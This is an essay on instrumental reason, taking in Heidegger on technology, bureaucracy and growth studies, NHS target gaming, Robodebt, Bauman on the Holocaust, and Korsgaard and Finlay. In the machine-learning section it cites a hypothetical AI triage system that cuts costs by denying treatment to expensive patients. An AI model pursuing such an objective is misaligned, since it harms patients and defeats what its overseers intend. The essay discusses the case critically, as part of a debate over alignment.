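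Heidegger imagines someone objecting that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and he replies that it is so only as something on call for tour groups sent by the vacation industry. He also warns that people may end up "deriving all [their] standards" from what ordering reveals, so that even the standards by which they judge ends come from that outlook. He distrusts the hope of getting technology "spiritually in hand". In his view, people who think of technology as a tool naturally think the remedy is to master it, and the will to master is part of the trouble.

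Enframing can therefore occur without ends-blind rationality, and ends-blind rationality without enframing. The elected board assesses its ends and still treats the river as stock. A peasant who sows whatever field his lord tells him to, and never asks why, is blind to ends. Yet in Heidegger's account of the old farming, he leaves the seed to the forces of growth and does not treat the soil as stock.

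This limits how far Heidegger counts as a critic of instrumental reason. Horkheimer's subjective reason lacks judgement of ends, but Heidegger does not think that restoring it would cure what worries him. He doesn't blame any class of people either. Marcuse had to bring in the owners and managers himself when he turned Heidegger's analysis "into a concept of social domination", as Lotz puts it in *The origin of one-dimensionality*.

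Heidegger's remedy is unclear. He says people should neither push on blindly with technology nor curse it as the work of the devil, and he hopes that reflection, and perhaps art, will let things show up differently. In his 1955 speech he recommends *releasement*, which means using technical devices while staying free to let go of them. The board could adopt this attitude wholeheartedly and still have to decide, without any help from Heidegger, whether to stop the turbines while the salmon are running.

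### "Science does not think"

Heidegger's remark that science does not think comes from a lecture course at Freiburg, and *On Heidegger's phrase "Science does not think"* dates it to towards the end of 1951. He admitted that the remark was shocking, but said that not thinking was science's good fortune because it kept research on its own course. He was not singling out scientists. He repeated throughout the course that nobody is really thinking yet, and warned that even years spent studying the great philosophers did not guarantee that a person thinks.

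Heidegger qualified the remark in a later lecture in *What Is Called Thinking?*. He said that science does not think "in the sense in which thinkers think", but that this does not entitle thinkers to ignore science.

Heidegger gave his "Memorial Address" in Messkirch in October 1955 to mark the 175th anniversary of the local composer Conradin Kreutzer's birth. That July, eighteen Nobel Prize winners meeting on Lake Constance had declared science a road to a happier life, and Heidegger thought they had not asked what kind of age they were living in.

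Heidegger distinguishes two kinds of thinking. *Calculative thinking* means taking account of given conditions to make them serve particular purposes, and counting on definite results. It need not involve numbers, so a wedding planner does it as much as an engineer. *Meditative thinking* is reflection on the meaning of what there is, and anyone can practise it by considering what lies close at hand. He says that each is "justified and needed in its own way", but he fears that people may one day accept calculative thinking as the only kind.

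Gilabert (2022), in *Fundamentum scientiae*, finds a certain paradox in the claim that science does not think, since doing science involves thinking. Applying the substitution test to "think" instead of "reason" shows where the paradox comes from. If "think" means skill with means, the claim is false, because scientists have that skill. If it means judgement of ends and means, the claim is plausible, and Weber would have agreed that science cannot settle ultimate values. Heidegger used the word in a third sense. He said that thinking in this sense yields no usable practical wisdom, so it would not tell anyone which ends to pursue.

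The phrase "reflection on how things come to show up as they do" fits better than the first two. The lecture and the speech then agree, and Heidegger has not shifted from one claim to the other. Scientists do not reflect in this way when they do science, but planning and research are another kind of thinking.

It is less clear whether the remark is more than a definition. *On Heidegger's phrase* stresses its circularity and treats it as a way of defining "thinking". Babich (1995), in *Heidegger's philosophy of science*, connects it with a more substantial point, that the sciences cannot represent their own essence in scientific terms. For example, a chemist cannot find out what chemistry is by analysing substances in her laboratory.

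That seems right but incomplete, because scientists sometimes question the basic character of what they study. In 1905 Albert Einstein asked what it means to say that two distant events happen at the same time, and his answer changed physics. According to Parrini's *Science as Thinking Reason*, Heidegger himself recognized in his 1929 book on Kant that scientific activity can raise such questions. A defender could say that Einstein was a thinker while he asked the question and a scientist when he went back to his equations, but then nothing a scientist did could count as science thinking.

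In the speech, Heidegger makes a version of the normative claim in its mildest form, that calculation is thinking but not the whole of it. He thinks the missing part is meditation, however, rather than judgement of ends. He supports this with the premise that human beings are by nature meditative, so that people who only calculated would have thrown away what is special about them. He asserts the premise more than he argues for it. He also says that modern people are "thought-less" and in flight from thinking, while granting that nobody has ever planned and researched so much. He explains that he means meditative thinking, so the argument is consistent, but "thoughtless" criticises as well as describes, and his listeners would have heard a scolding as well as a distinction.

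### Could any evidence count against his history?

Heidegger presents enframing as something that happened to the West. He argues that it was already at work, though not yet apparent, in modern physics, which began in the seventeenth century. Machine-powered technology began only in the second half of the eighteenth, so it seems that people discovered the science first and then applied it. "Reckoned chronologically, this is correct," Heidegger writes, but he thinks it misses the truth. He calls the process a *destining*, which sets people on a way of revealing that no human decision brought about.

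Heidegger's example of older technology is a windmill, which uses the wind as it blows and stores no energy. But medieval millers dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they needed it. Heidegger could say that the millpond was not a case of enframing, because the miller still related to the stream in a different way, or that it was an early case that nobody could yet recognise. As long as he can use either reply, no discovery about the Middle Ages will count against him.

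Heidegger made a riskier claim in the 1955 speech, that the technical relation to the world developed in the seventeenth century, at first only in Europe, and was altogether alien to earlier ages. A historian could dispute that by pointing to millponds, which stored water for power long before then.

It is also hard to say whether the history is a criticism. Heidegger says that there is "no demonry of technology" and that enframing grants people something. But he also speaks of "monstrousness" on the Rhine, says modern technology makes an unreasonable demand on nature, and calls enframing the supreme danger. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) takes him to fear the loss of non-technological value, as when people no longer see a forest as sacred. This reading makes him easier to argue with, since a critic can then ask whether the electricity is worth the loss. Heidegger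 would probably resist the reading because it invites people to weigh sacredness against electricity, which looks like another calculation.

Heidegger would presumably say that his history explains how things come to be there for anyone to describe or evaluate, and so is neither description nor evaluation itself. It is more useful to separate the history into its parts. The claim that modern people mostly treat things and one another as stock is a description, and evidence bears on it. Heidegger himself offers the phrase "human resources" as evidence for it, so an angler who has sat at the same bend of the Rhine for forty years, wanting nothing in particular from it, can count as evidence against it. "Monstrousness" and "danger" are evaluations and need a standard. Nothing could confirm or refute the claim about destining, and the example of the power station works just as well without it.

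### The sentence from Bremen

*Understanding Heidegger on Technology*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Heidegger became rector of Freiburg and joined the Nazi party in 1933. In December 1949, while officially banned from teaching, he gave a series of lectures in Bremen. One of them contains the sentence that poses the greatest difficulty for anyone who wants to use his account of technology.

In a lecture translated by Andrew Mitchell in *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures* (2012), Heidegger says that farming has become a mechanized industry, "in essence the same as the production of corpses" at the Nazi death camps. He says the same of blockades that starve whole countries and of the production of hydrogen bombs. He later expanded the lecture into his essay on technology, keeping the remark about agriculture but dropping the comparisons. The original sentence first appeared in print in Germany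 in 1984. Julian describes it as the only known exception to Heidegger's postwar silence about the death camps.

A writer in The New York Review of Books points out that Heidegger does not call the killing murder. His phrase about corpses mentions no killers and suggests a machine running by itself. Vadén (2014), in *Industrial agriculture and concentration camps or the will and evil*, says the genocide is lost like a drop in the sea of the West's "forgetting of Being", Heidegger's phrase for its neglect of what it is for anything to be. But Vadén also thinks the passage sums up Heidegger's view of technology well. If so, Heidegger's readers can't treat the passage as a lapse and leave his analysis of technology as it was.

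Heidegger's analysis is about how things show up, and grain and prisoners can both show up as stock. It therefore leaves out the difference between a farm, which feeds people, and the camps, which murdered them. The order form in the blind freight office doesn't record what the cargo is for, and a Heideggerian description of the office would also omit this.

A defender can reply that, in the essay on technology, Heidegger says enframing is not an essence "in the sense of a genus". Turbines and radio transmitters are not kinds of enframing in the way that oaks and birches are kinds of tree. So calling two things the same in essence does not put them in one class, still less imply that they are equally bad. In *What Is Called Thinking?* he says that poetry and thinking are essentially close, and that this closeness establishes their difference instead of erasing it. On this reading, the Bremen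 sentence means that the same way of seeing lies behind both the mechanized farm and the camp, and Heidegger wants his listeners to find the farm more disturbing without finding the camp any less so.

The reply shows that Heidegger did not say farming is as wicked as genocide, but he still left out how the two differ. He could draw distinctions elsewhere in the lecture. Shortly before the sentence, he contrasts the coffin that a village carpenter makes for a dead peasant with the products of the big city's burial industry, and he dwells on what the village coffin means to the household and the neighbours.

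Enframing also explains the camps badly. The Nazis murdered people whose labour they needed in the middle of a war, which makes little sense if they saw those people only as stock. To explain the murders, a historian has to say what the murderers wanted and whom they hated, and those are facts about ends.

Heidegger's private notebooks from 1942 to 1948 make a charitable reading harder still. *Anti-Semitism, Anti-Marxism, and Technophobia* reports that in them he calls Jewry "the principle of destruction" in the age of metaphysics. In his essay he holds no group of people responsible for enframing, but in the notebooks he blames destruction on the Jews, who were its victims. This doesn't refute what he says about the Rhine, but it is a reason not to trust his silence about ends.

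### A Heideggerian reading of machine learning

In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers in a model until the model does well on examples. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, reads this practice through Heidegger. He grants that the engineering works and says he is offering an interpretation, not claiming that software literally does what Heidegger described.

Part of Shakeri's reading closely follows the essay on technology. The *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, scores how relevant each piece of a text is to the others and turns the scores into shares that add up to one, so more weight for one piece means less for the rest. Shakeri sees a parallel with enframing because every kind of significance has to appear as a share on a single scale.

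He makes the same point about fairness. Designers who want a fair model can ask for the smallest error that keeps the disparity between two groups within a limit:

minimise L(θ) subject to d(G₁, G₂) ≤ ε

Here L(θ) is the model's error when its adjustable numbers are θ, d measures the disparity between groups G₁ and G₂, and ε is the largest disparity the designers will allow. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of applicants in one group and 55% in the other, and the designers set ε at 5 percentage points. They then have to cut the gap from 15 points to 5, which may make the model less accurate. Shakeri thinks such work is important but says it turns justice into one more quantity to trade off. Like the elected board on the Rhine, the bank's designers have chosen a better end but still calculate with it.

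The rest of his argument draws on Heidegger's earlier *Being and Time* (1927), especially its idea of *Care*, the concern people have for their own lives because they know they will die. An AI system does not face death, so in Shakeri's view nothing matters to it, and it cannot ask whether it ought to be optimizing at all. One of his examples is a medical triage system that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. He concludes that trying to build artificial general intelligence is a category error because it confuses calculation with Care.

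Shakeri is therefore making a strong form of the normative claim. He thinks calculation without Care differs in kind from human judgement, and that no amount of improvement would turn one into the other. He also accepts part of the descriptive claim, since he agrees that such calculation exists and is effective. He says companies and bureaucracies often behave as if they were trapped in it too, but he doesn't try to measure how often.

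That admission weakens his claim that the lack of Care is "genuinely explanatory". Hospital managers know that they will die, and some still turn away expensive patients to save money. If people who have Care do this, its absence can't explain the harm. Shakeri answers that a manager can at least feel that something is wrong and stop. That is a real difference in how the harm might end, but it doesn't explain why the harm began.

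He also calls alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as people intend, a pseudo-problem, because nobody needs to make a calculator care about human values. He may be right that engineers do not need to give machines moral concern, but alignment can also mean keeping a system from pursuing a harmful objective, and his own triage system has that problem. He proposes calibrating such systems as instruments instead, but whoever calibrates the triage system must still find an objective that does not leave expensive patients untreated.

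## Are modern institutions really governed by reasoning that ignores ends?

Modern institutions contain plenty of reasoning that ignores ends, and some of it works well, but nobody has shown that it governs them. Much of the evidence is about something slightly different, such as how officials get their jobs or how many reports a ministry produces. In some of the worst failures, people inside the institution saw that something was wrong, but their superiors carried on.

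### What "ends-blind" can mean

A critic who calls an institution ends-blind may be talking about its procedures, its staff or its targets.

The fact that a procedure could serve any end doesn't show that nobody has judged the end. A freight office that ignores what its shipments are for can use the same order form for a relief agency and an arms dealer, but so can a manager who considers the purpose of each shipment.

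The clerks never ask what the cargo is for, but this is a fact about the staff, and it may be a harmless division of labour. If the citizens of the port have argued about which cargoes to admit, and a board enforces their decision at the gate, then the port as an institution assesses its ends even though most people who work there do not.

Now suppose the owner pays a bonus for every truck that leaves within an hour of an order. The clerks send trucks out half empty and put off awkward loads. They are working toward a number that once indicated good service, and the service gets worse. This organization pursues a measure in place of its purpose, and it can do so even if everyone in it knows that purpose.

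The critics claim that people in modern institutions mostly do not assess the ends they serve. To support this claim, a researcher has to look at the people who write the forms, set the bonuses and sit on the board, as well as at the forms and the clerks who use them.

### Do Weberian officials make countries richer?

Weber thought that trained career officials outperform the alternatives, and sociologists have tested a version of this idea on whole economies. In *Bureaucracy and Growth*, Evans and Rauch (1999) studied 35 developing countries between 1970 and 1990. They used the answers of 126 experts to build a ten-item "Weberianness" scale, which includes how many senior officials entered by examination, how long they stayed, how far they could rise and how their pay compared with private salaries. They asked the experts to describe each bureaucracy rather than rate its performance, because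 someone who knows that South Korea boomed may be tempted to rate its officials highly.

Scores ran from 1 for Kenya to 13.5 for Singapore. The correlation between score and growth was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. After Evans and Rauch allowed for each country's income and schooling in 1965, one extra point on the scale was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth in income per head over the twenty years. By that estimate, a country with Mexico's score of 8.5 would have grown about 75 points more than a country with Argentina's 3.8, if both had started with the same income and schooling. The scores had almost no correlation with initial income, so richer countries did not simply have more Weberian officials to begin with.

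A lot of this depends on Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which had both high scores and very fast growth. The effect was 0.615 standard deviations in the basic analysis, but it fell to 0.247 once Evans and Rauch controlled for whether a country was one of those four. When they controlled for East Asia, Africa and Latin America together, it was no longer statistically significant, although they call this an extremely stringent test because the three regions contain more than half the sample.

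Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell (2020), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, re-examined the question using data from around the world, some of it going back to 1789. South Korea and Kenya differ in many ways besides how they recruit officials, so comparing countries can make recruitment look responsible for the effects of other differences. The long records let Cornell and her colleagues control for whatever stays constant about each country. They concluded that earlier studies had "vastly overstated" the relationship between bureaucracy and growth. Their own estimates were mostly positive, but modest and usually not statistically significant. If there is an effect, they think it may be short-term and stronger in recent decades. The working paper *Bureaucratic Effects* reports a strong relationship between Weberian institutions and poverty reduction in 29 countries, but it uses the Evans and Rauch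 data, so it isn't independent support.

Even the original result would not have helped the critics much. The scale measures recruitment and careers, not whether officials consider what their work is for. It also omits rule-governed decision-making, the feature critics complain about most, which Evans and Rauch remark might increase efficiency up to a point and then produce rigidity. Their explanation of why merit recruitment works even counts against the critics. They suggest that officials who earned their posts are more likely to adopt shared norms and goals as their own, and so less likely to take bribes. On this account, a ministry of such officials is effective partly because they care about what it is trying to do.

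### Reports that nobody reads

Counting an institution's procedures is no better as a guide to what governs it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations often adopt formal procedures because laws, professions and public opinion expect them to, whether or not these help with the work. For example, a company may set up a personnel department because respectable companies are expected to have one. This gives the organization what they call legitimacy, which helps it get loans from investors and funding from governments, and makes courts slower to find it negligent.

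Meyer and Rowan's best example is economic forecasting. A firm hires economists to produce statistical analyses, and although "no one may read, understand, or believe them", the analyses reassure investors and customers. If the firm's plan fails, its managers can point to the analyses as proof that they were prudent. Meyer and Rowan make a similar point about accountants, who often have to value a department whose contribution is quite unclear. The accountants assume the department must be necessary and enter what such services cost elsewhere.

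On this account, organizations that rely on such procedures for support tend to depart from them in daily work, because following them to the letter would get in the way. This is much less true where customers can easily judge the product. An education is harder to inspect than a car, so schools depend more on having the right certificates and timetables.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, counting cost-benefit studies will overstate the influence of calculation, because some of those studies don't affect any decision. But their article is mainly a theory, drawing on earlier research about the gap between plans and practice, and they don't estimate how many organizations fit it. They also leave open what guides people when they depart from official plans. A teacher who ignores the official curriculum may be thinking hard about what her pupils need or repeating what she taught last year.

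A critic can still find some support here. The manager who commissions a report that nobody will read is using instrumental reason, because the report is an effective means of getting funds. Meyer and Rowan also say that the accepted formulas present social purposes as technical ones, which is very close to what Habermas said about technocracy. In such an organization calculation has prestige, and people who want money or protection have to defer to it. In that sense it dominates how people justify decisions, though they may still make them on other grounds.

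Bezes and colleagues also object to the idea of an iron cage in every part of life. They trace its appeal partly to the systematic mass murder of the twentieth century and the absurdities of postwar consumer capitalism, which made it tempting to see one dark process behind everything. They recommend studying particular fields, such as environmental regulation or large farms, and examining how each field's technical logic conflicts with outside interests and values. Researchers can then find that calculation prevailed in some fields but not others.

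### Hitting the target and missing the point

The English health service is a good first case because the government tried to attach real consequences to measured performance. From 2001 it gave each health organization a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based on about fifty kinds of target, of which a few counted most. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked public humiliation and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without star ratings, which allows a rough comparison.

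The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The proportion of people on the list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

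Some of these figures were false. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of their entering. Another target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within twelve hours, and some met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

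In the worst case, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and that is probably an underestimate.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed the targets. Because nobody audited the data systematically, Bevan and Hood say they can't tell how much of the improvement was real or how much it had worsened care that nobody measured. But the fall in long waits was probably at least partly real. Long waits had been a chronic problem for forty years before the targets, and the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that shorter stays in emergency departments had made patients more satisfied.

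This is strong evidence that organizations can pursue a measure in place of a purpose, and do it very well, but weaker evidence that the people in them don't consider ends. Ministers chose waiting times as a target because patients hated waiting, which is a fairly sensible judgement about ends. The managers who moved the trolleys presumably knew that a trolley in a hallway is not a proper bed. Bevan and Hood describe "reactive gamers", who broadly share the government's goals but cheat the system when they have reason and opportunity. They also describe staff who did the opposite, such as those at St George's in London, who twice reported their own poor results in heart and lung transplants and stopped operating before anyone made them.

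Bevan and Hood worry that targets discourage such people, because staff who report honestly see others do better by cheating. If so, staff can still see what hospitals are for, but the system puts them at a disadvantage when they act on that knowledge.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme that billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts they did not owe, or did not owe in full. It became known as Robodebt, the name its critics gave it. It looks like a clear example of a system that calculates without regard to its purpose, and it is also a good test of whether such a system is effective.

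In Australia, a person's unemployment benefit depends on what she earns each fortnight. But the tax office usually knew only what each employer had paid her over a longer period, often the whole year. Under the scheme, the Department of Human Services compared the two records and asked people to explain any difference, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the department spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what they had earned.

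Suppose a woman earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining sixteen, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing in that time. Her income for the year is 13,000 dollars, an average of 500 dollars a fortnight. The software therefore treats her as having hidden 500 dollars in each of the sixteen fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 100, she appears to have been overpaid by 200 dollars each time, and she gets a bill for 3,200 dollars that she doesn't owe.

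Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes, but people who go on and off benefits are the least likely to have a steady income.

Officials had used averaging before, but they had also investigated individual cases, for example by contacting employers. The new scheme removed most of that work and moved the burden of proof to the recipient. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement with the victims in 2021. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million of it, and he called the episode a shameful chapter in the country's administration. The settlement gave the victims 112 million dollars on top of their refunds.

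A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts, and she was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Holmes also found that government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the problem, and she found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. In 2018 an outside law firm gave a similar warning in a draft, and officials never asked for the final version. Holmes described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's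 lack of a legal basis.

The consequences have taken years. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two department heads, had together broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticized how the commission had reached it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another $475 million, subject to court approval, to settle an appeal that relied on evidence from the Royal Commission.

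### Was Robodebt skill with means?

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, separate two kinds of harm from automated government. A system can fail to work as advertised, or it can work "too well" as an instrument, for instance by treating people coldly or by crowding out every value except the one it optimizes. Better testing and independent audits can deal with the first kind of harm, but a system that works flawlessly and leaves no room for competing values would still pass the audit.

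Robodebt barely worked as a way of finding out who owed money, though people often talk about it as if it had worked too well. The error in its averaging rule was easy to explain, and several people did explain it. The scheme also failed to save money. According to the Royal Commission's figures, it cost about 971 million dollars and saved about 406 million, a net loss of roughly 565 million before the later compensation.

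For several years, the scheme did succeed in letting ministers announce large savings and show that they were tough on people who cheated, and in letting senior officials give ministers what they wanted. The people who kept legal advice in draft were quite skilful at keeping it going. As with Marcuse's claims about technology, calling the scheme "effective" means little without saying what it was effective at.

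Some staff saw what was wrong with Robodebt. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, warned her superiors that the department was in effect taking money from people who did not owe it. Lawyers had advised against the scheme before the first letter went out. The department pursued a figure, the promised savings, instead of its purpose of paying people the right amount, and managers disregarded or suppressed the judgement of those who noticed.

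A critic in Horkheimer's tradition could answer that this is exactly what she means by rationality that ignores ends, since the savings target overrode every other consideration. She would be right about the target, but Robodebt is then poor evidence that such reasoning is effective, because the calculation was wrong precisely because it ignored its purpose. A clerk who cared whether the woman in the example really owed 3,200 dollars would have asked when she had earned her 13,000 dollars.

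Mökander and Schroeder suggest that automating policy could help citizens argue about its objective, because someone has to write that objective down. But the written objective may not be the one that guides the policy, as Robodebt shows. Its stated aim was to recover overpayments.

### Bauman, bureaucracy and the Holocaust

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman made the most serious case for the descriptive claim in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that the murder of Europe's Jews depended on the ordinary abilities of a modern state and was not a relapse into barbarism. Modern organization, he said, was a necessary condition for the murder, and nothing in its rules would have stopped it. He did not say that bureaucracy caused it or that modern societies always tend towards genocide.

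Bauman's explanation is distance. When a task is divided among thousands of people, most of them never see the result. Each answers to a superior for doing one part properly, and comes to feel that this is his whole duty. He comes to see the people affected as quantities. The historian Raul Hilberg, on whose work Bauman relied, had shown that the German railways charged by the kilometre to transport Jews to the death camps, with half fares for children and a discount for large groups. The railway clerks who worked out those fares are about the closest historical parallel to the clerks in the freight office.

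Paul du Gay replied in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000) that officials have an ethic of their own, which Bauman mistook for a lack of one. An official who applies the rules to everyone, whatever his own enthusiasms, has made a moral commitment. This commitment protects citizens from officials who would help their friends or punish people they dislike. On du Gay's view, the Nazis attacked this ethic. In April 1933 they passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, and they demanded loyalty to Hitler above loyalty to procedure.

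Robodebt supports du Gay. Following the rule that an agency needs legal authority before it demands money would have stopped the scheme at the start, whatever anyone felt about the unemployed. But his defence is weaker where the law itself is wicked. A statute authorised the 1933 purge, and the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took citizenship from German Jews. An official who followed procedure perfectly could have administered both, and many career officials stayed in their jobs and did so. Du Gay can reply that the regime corrupted the civil service, but the civil service's ethic still didn't give those officials a sufficient reason to refuse.

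Historians have raised a different objection, that Bauman's account gives too much weight to officials who worked far from the killing. Germans and their helpers shot well over a million Jews at close range. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning studied a battalion of about 500 reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged men from Hamburg, who shot at least 38,000 people. Before their first massacre, in the Polish village of Józefów, their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at once. Browning attributes much of the battalion's participation to conformity and the wish not to leave the killing to comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, attributes it to hatred of Jews. They disagree sharply, but neither explanation relies on the killers' distance from what they were doing.

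The planners also cared about the ends they served. In *An Uncompromising Generation*, Michael Wildt followed the careers of the men who ran the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the Nazi police and security apparatus. Most had been to university, and about a third had doctorates. Many had been radical nationalists since their student days, and they moved between their offices in Berlin and the killing units in the east. They had thought for years about what ends to pursue, and their conclusions were terribly wrong.

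Bauman could accept much of this. He never denied that the aim came from Hitler and his followers, and his question was why so many other people helped. His answer is still persuasive for the railway clerks. But it describes staff who ignored ends while working for leaders who were fanatical about them, not an institution in which nobody assesses ends. The difference also matters for prevention. Teaching clerks to question the purpose of their work might have slowed the trains, but it would not have stopped Wildt's men, who already believed in that purpose.

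### How much of the claim survives?

The railway fares are enough to show that institutions sometimes reason in a way that ignores ends, and the hospital that harmed its patients' eyes by protecting its waiting times comes close to showing it too. The conditions that produced these cases, divided work and rewards tied to a number, are common in large organizations, so these are not freak cases.

Reasoning that ignores ends is effective only to the extent that the stated target matches the purpose. A clerk can write a good timetable for deportation trains without thinking about the passengers. The match was fairly good for waiting times in emergency departments, where patients did want to leave sooner, and very bad for averaged incomes. None of the evidence shows that ignoring ends makes an organization better at its work. The studies of growth come nearest to testing Weber's officials on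 a large scale, but they measure examinations and careers, and their results have shrunk as the data improved. The critics are right that reasoning of this kind can be formidable, but they have tended to assume it is efficient, perhaps because the cases where it is efficient are the frightening ones.

The claim that reasoning that ignores ends dominates modern institutions remains unproven. Calculation has great prestige, and a manager who wants money or protection usually has to argue in its terms. But no one has taken a representative sample of institutions and recorded how often anyone with authority asks what the work is for, or changes it as a result. Such a study would be difficult but possible. Researchers could, for example, go through the minutes of hospital boards and count the decisions in which members discussed a purpose that no target covered.

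The cases suggest a narrower claim. In Robodebt, and apparently in many English hospitals, people could see the purpose well enough, but they stayed quiet because they had something to lose by speaking up, or they spoke and nobody with power had to listen. They resemble Taylor's bureaucrat, who knows that the decision he has to make is senseless, more than the people Horkheimer describes, who have forgotten how to judge ends at all.

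## Is reasoning that cannot judge ends still reasoning?

Reasoning that cannot judge ends is still reasoning on almost any philosophical account. Philosophers disagree about whether practical reason includes more than reasoning about means, and about whether anyone has to take the means to an end that has no authority. There are good arguments for the mildest form of the normative claim, that reasoning which cannot judge ends is incomplete, but the strongest form, that it is not reason at all, adds little except a decision about how to use the word "reason".

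### Why take the means?

Nearly everyone would say that the traveller bound for Lisbon ought either to book the only train that gets there in time or to change her plans. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) complains that philosophers accept this requirement without explaining where it comes from. She concludes that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are ends they are required to have.

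Suppose a dockworker has resolved to give up smoking from today. He knows this means refusing the next cigarette, but he smokes it. Korsgaard's argument, applied to him, goes roughly as follows.

1. A requirement has to be something a person can break. If the docker could not fail to take the means to his ends, telling him to take them would not guide him.
2. If his end is simply whatever he wants most at the moment, he can't break the requirement. By smoking, he shows that he wanted the cigarette most.
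3. So his end must be something he has committed himself to, which may differ from what he wants most right now.
4. A commitment can count against a craving only if it has some authority that the craving lacks.
5. So if nothing gives any end such authority, nothing requires him to take the means.

Horkheimer thought that people who reason only about means end up frustrating their own aims. Korsgaard argues instead that a theory defeats itself, the view that practical reason contains only a rule about means. Her argument therefore allows that the docker might give up smoking easily, even if no philosopher could explain why he had to refuse that cigarette.

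Her fourth step brings in the authority of ends, but it may give the critics less than they need. A person's resolve might be enough to give an end authority over him, without further grounds for thinking it good. The clerks in the blind freight office could be devoted to punctual delivery in this way. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, raises a related difficulty by describing what he calls cleverness, the ability to pursue an end effectively while believing that it is bad. A manager may think it wrong to ship land mines, do it anyway for the money, and choose the best route. If she forgets the customs forms, she has made the same mistake as someone who forgets them when shipping insulin.

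Some Kantians also think Korsgaard confuses instrumental norms with moral ones. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* argues that she does so by tracing both to a single source.

### Turning the argument round

Korsgaard starts from the requirement to take the means to our ends and infers that reason must also require some ends. Finlay, in *Against All Reason* (2023, originally written 2000–2003), thinks instead that reason requires no ends, and infers that it doesn't require people to take the means either.

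Finlay says that a genuine command of reason would have to pass two tests. People must be able to break it, and it must be so plainly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. Simple versions of such a command fail the second test. If reason required people to take the means to whatever they desired, a man who wanted to give his wife a sapphire ring, and could get one only by stealing it, would have to steal it, when he must be free to drop the plan instead. But reason can't require people to drop their desires either. Someone who values world peace, and believes it can be achieved only by slaughtering half the world's population, should not have to stop valuing peace.

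After several such repairs, Finlay arrives at a version that seems beyond challenge. If a person intends an end and believes that some step is necessary for it, she ought either to intend the step or to stop intending the end.

He then argues that nobody can break this rule. A woman walking through a dark room wants to see where the kitten is so that she doesn't step on it, and she believes she has to turn on the light. The light will also startle the fish, but she doesn't intend that, because startling the fish doesn't help her see the kitten. But as long as she thinks the light is the only way, trying to see the kitten includes trying to turn on the light. Intending the end already involves intending the step, so the rule is a description of intending rather than a command.

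Finlay would say the docker hasn't broken the rule. Perhaps the docker thinks one more cigarette is compatible with giving up, or perhaps he has abandoned his resolution, if only for a few minutes. In that case, he may still wish he were giving up, but he doesn't intend to.

The weakness of this reply is that Finlay can explain any lapse by saying that the docker changed his mind or lost sight of the connection. Korsgaard can describe the same lapse as a broken commitment, so examples probably can't decide between them. She adds that someone who let every temptation cancel his plans would never really will anything, and would exist only as a series of impulses, not as an agent. Finlay answers that past resolutions don't generally bind people. If he had resolved as a child never to make his own children eat vegetables, and had never consciously taken it back, he would not be irrational to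 insist on vegetables now. The example is persuasive about resolutions made in childhood, but less so about one the docker made at breakfast.

On Finlay's view, people use ordinary theoretical reason to find out how to satisfy their desires. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends Kant's account of means and ends, also treats the question of how to achieve something as theoretical, because the answer states a fact. If so, a clerk working out the cheapest route is reasoning in the same sense as an astronomer working out the date of an eclipse. Anyone who says the clerk is not reasoning would have to say the same of the astronomer, since she doesn't judge ends in her calculation either.

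### The man who does not care about Tuesdays

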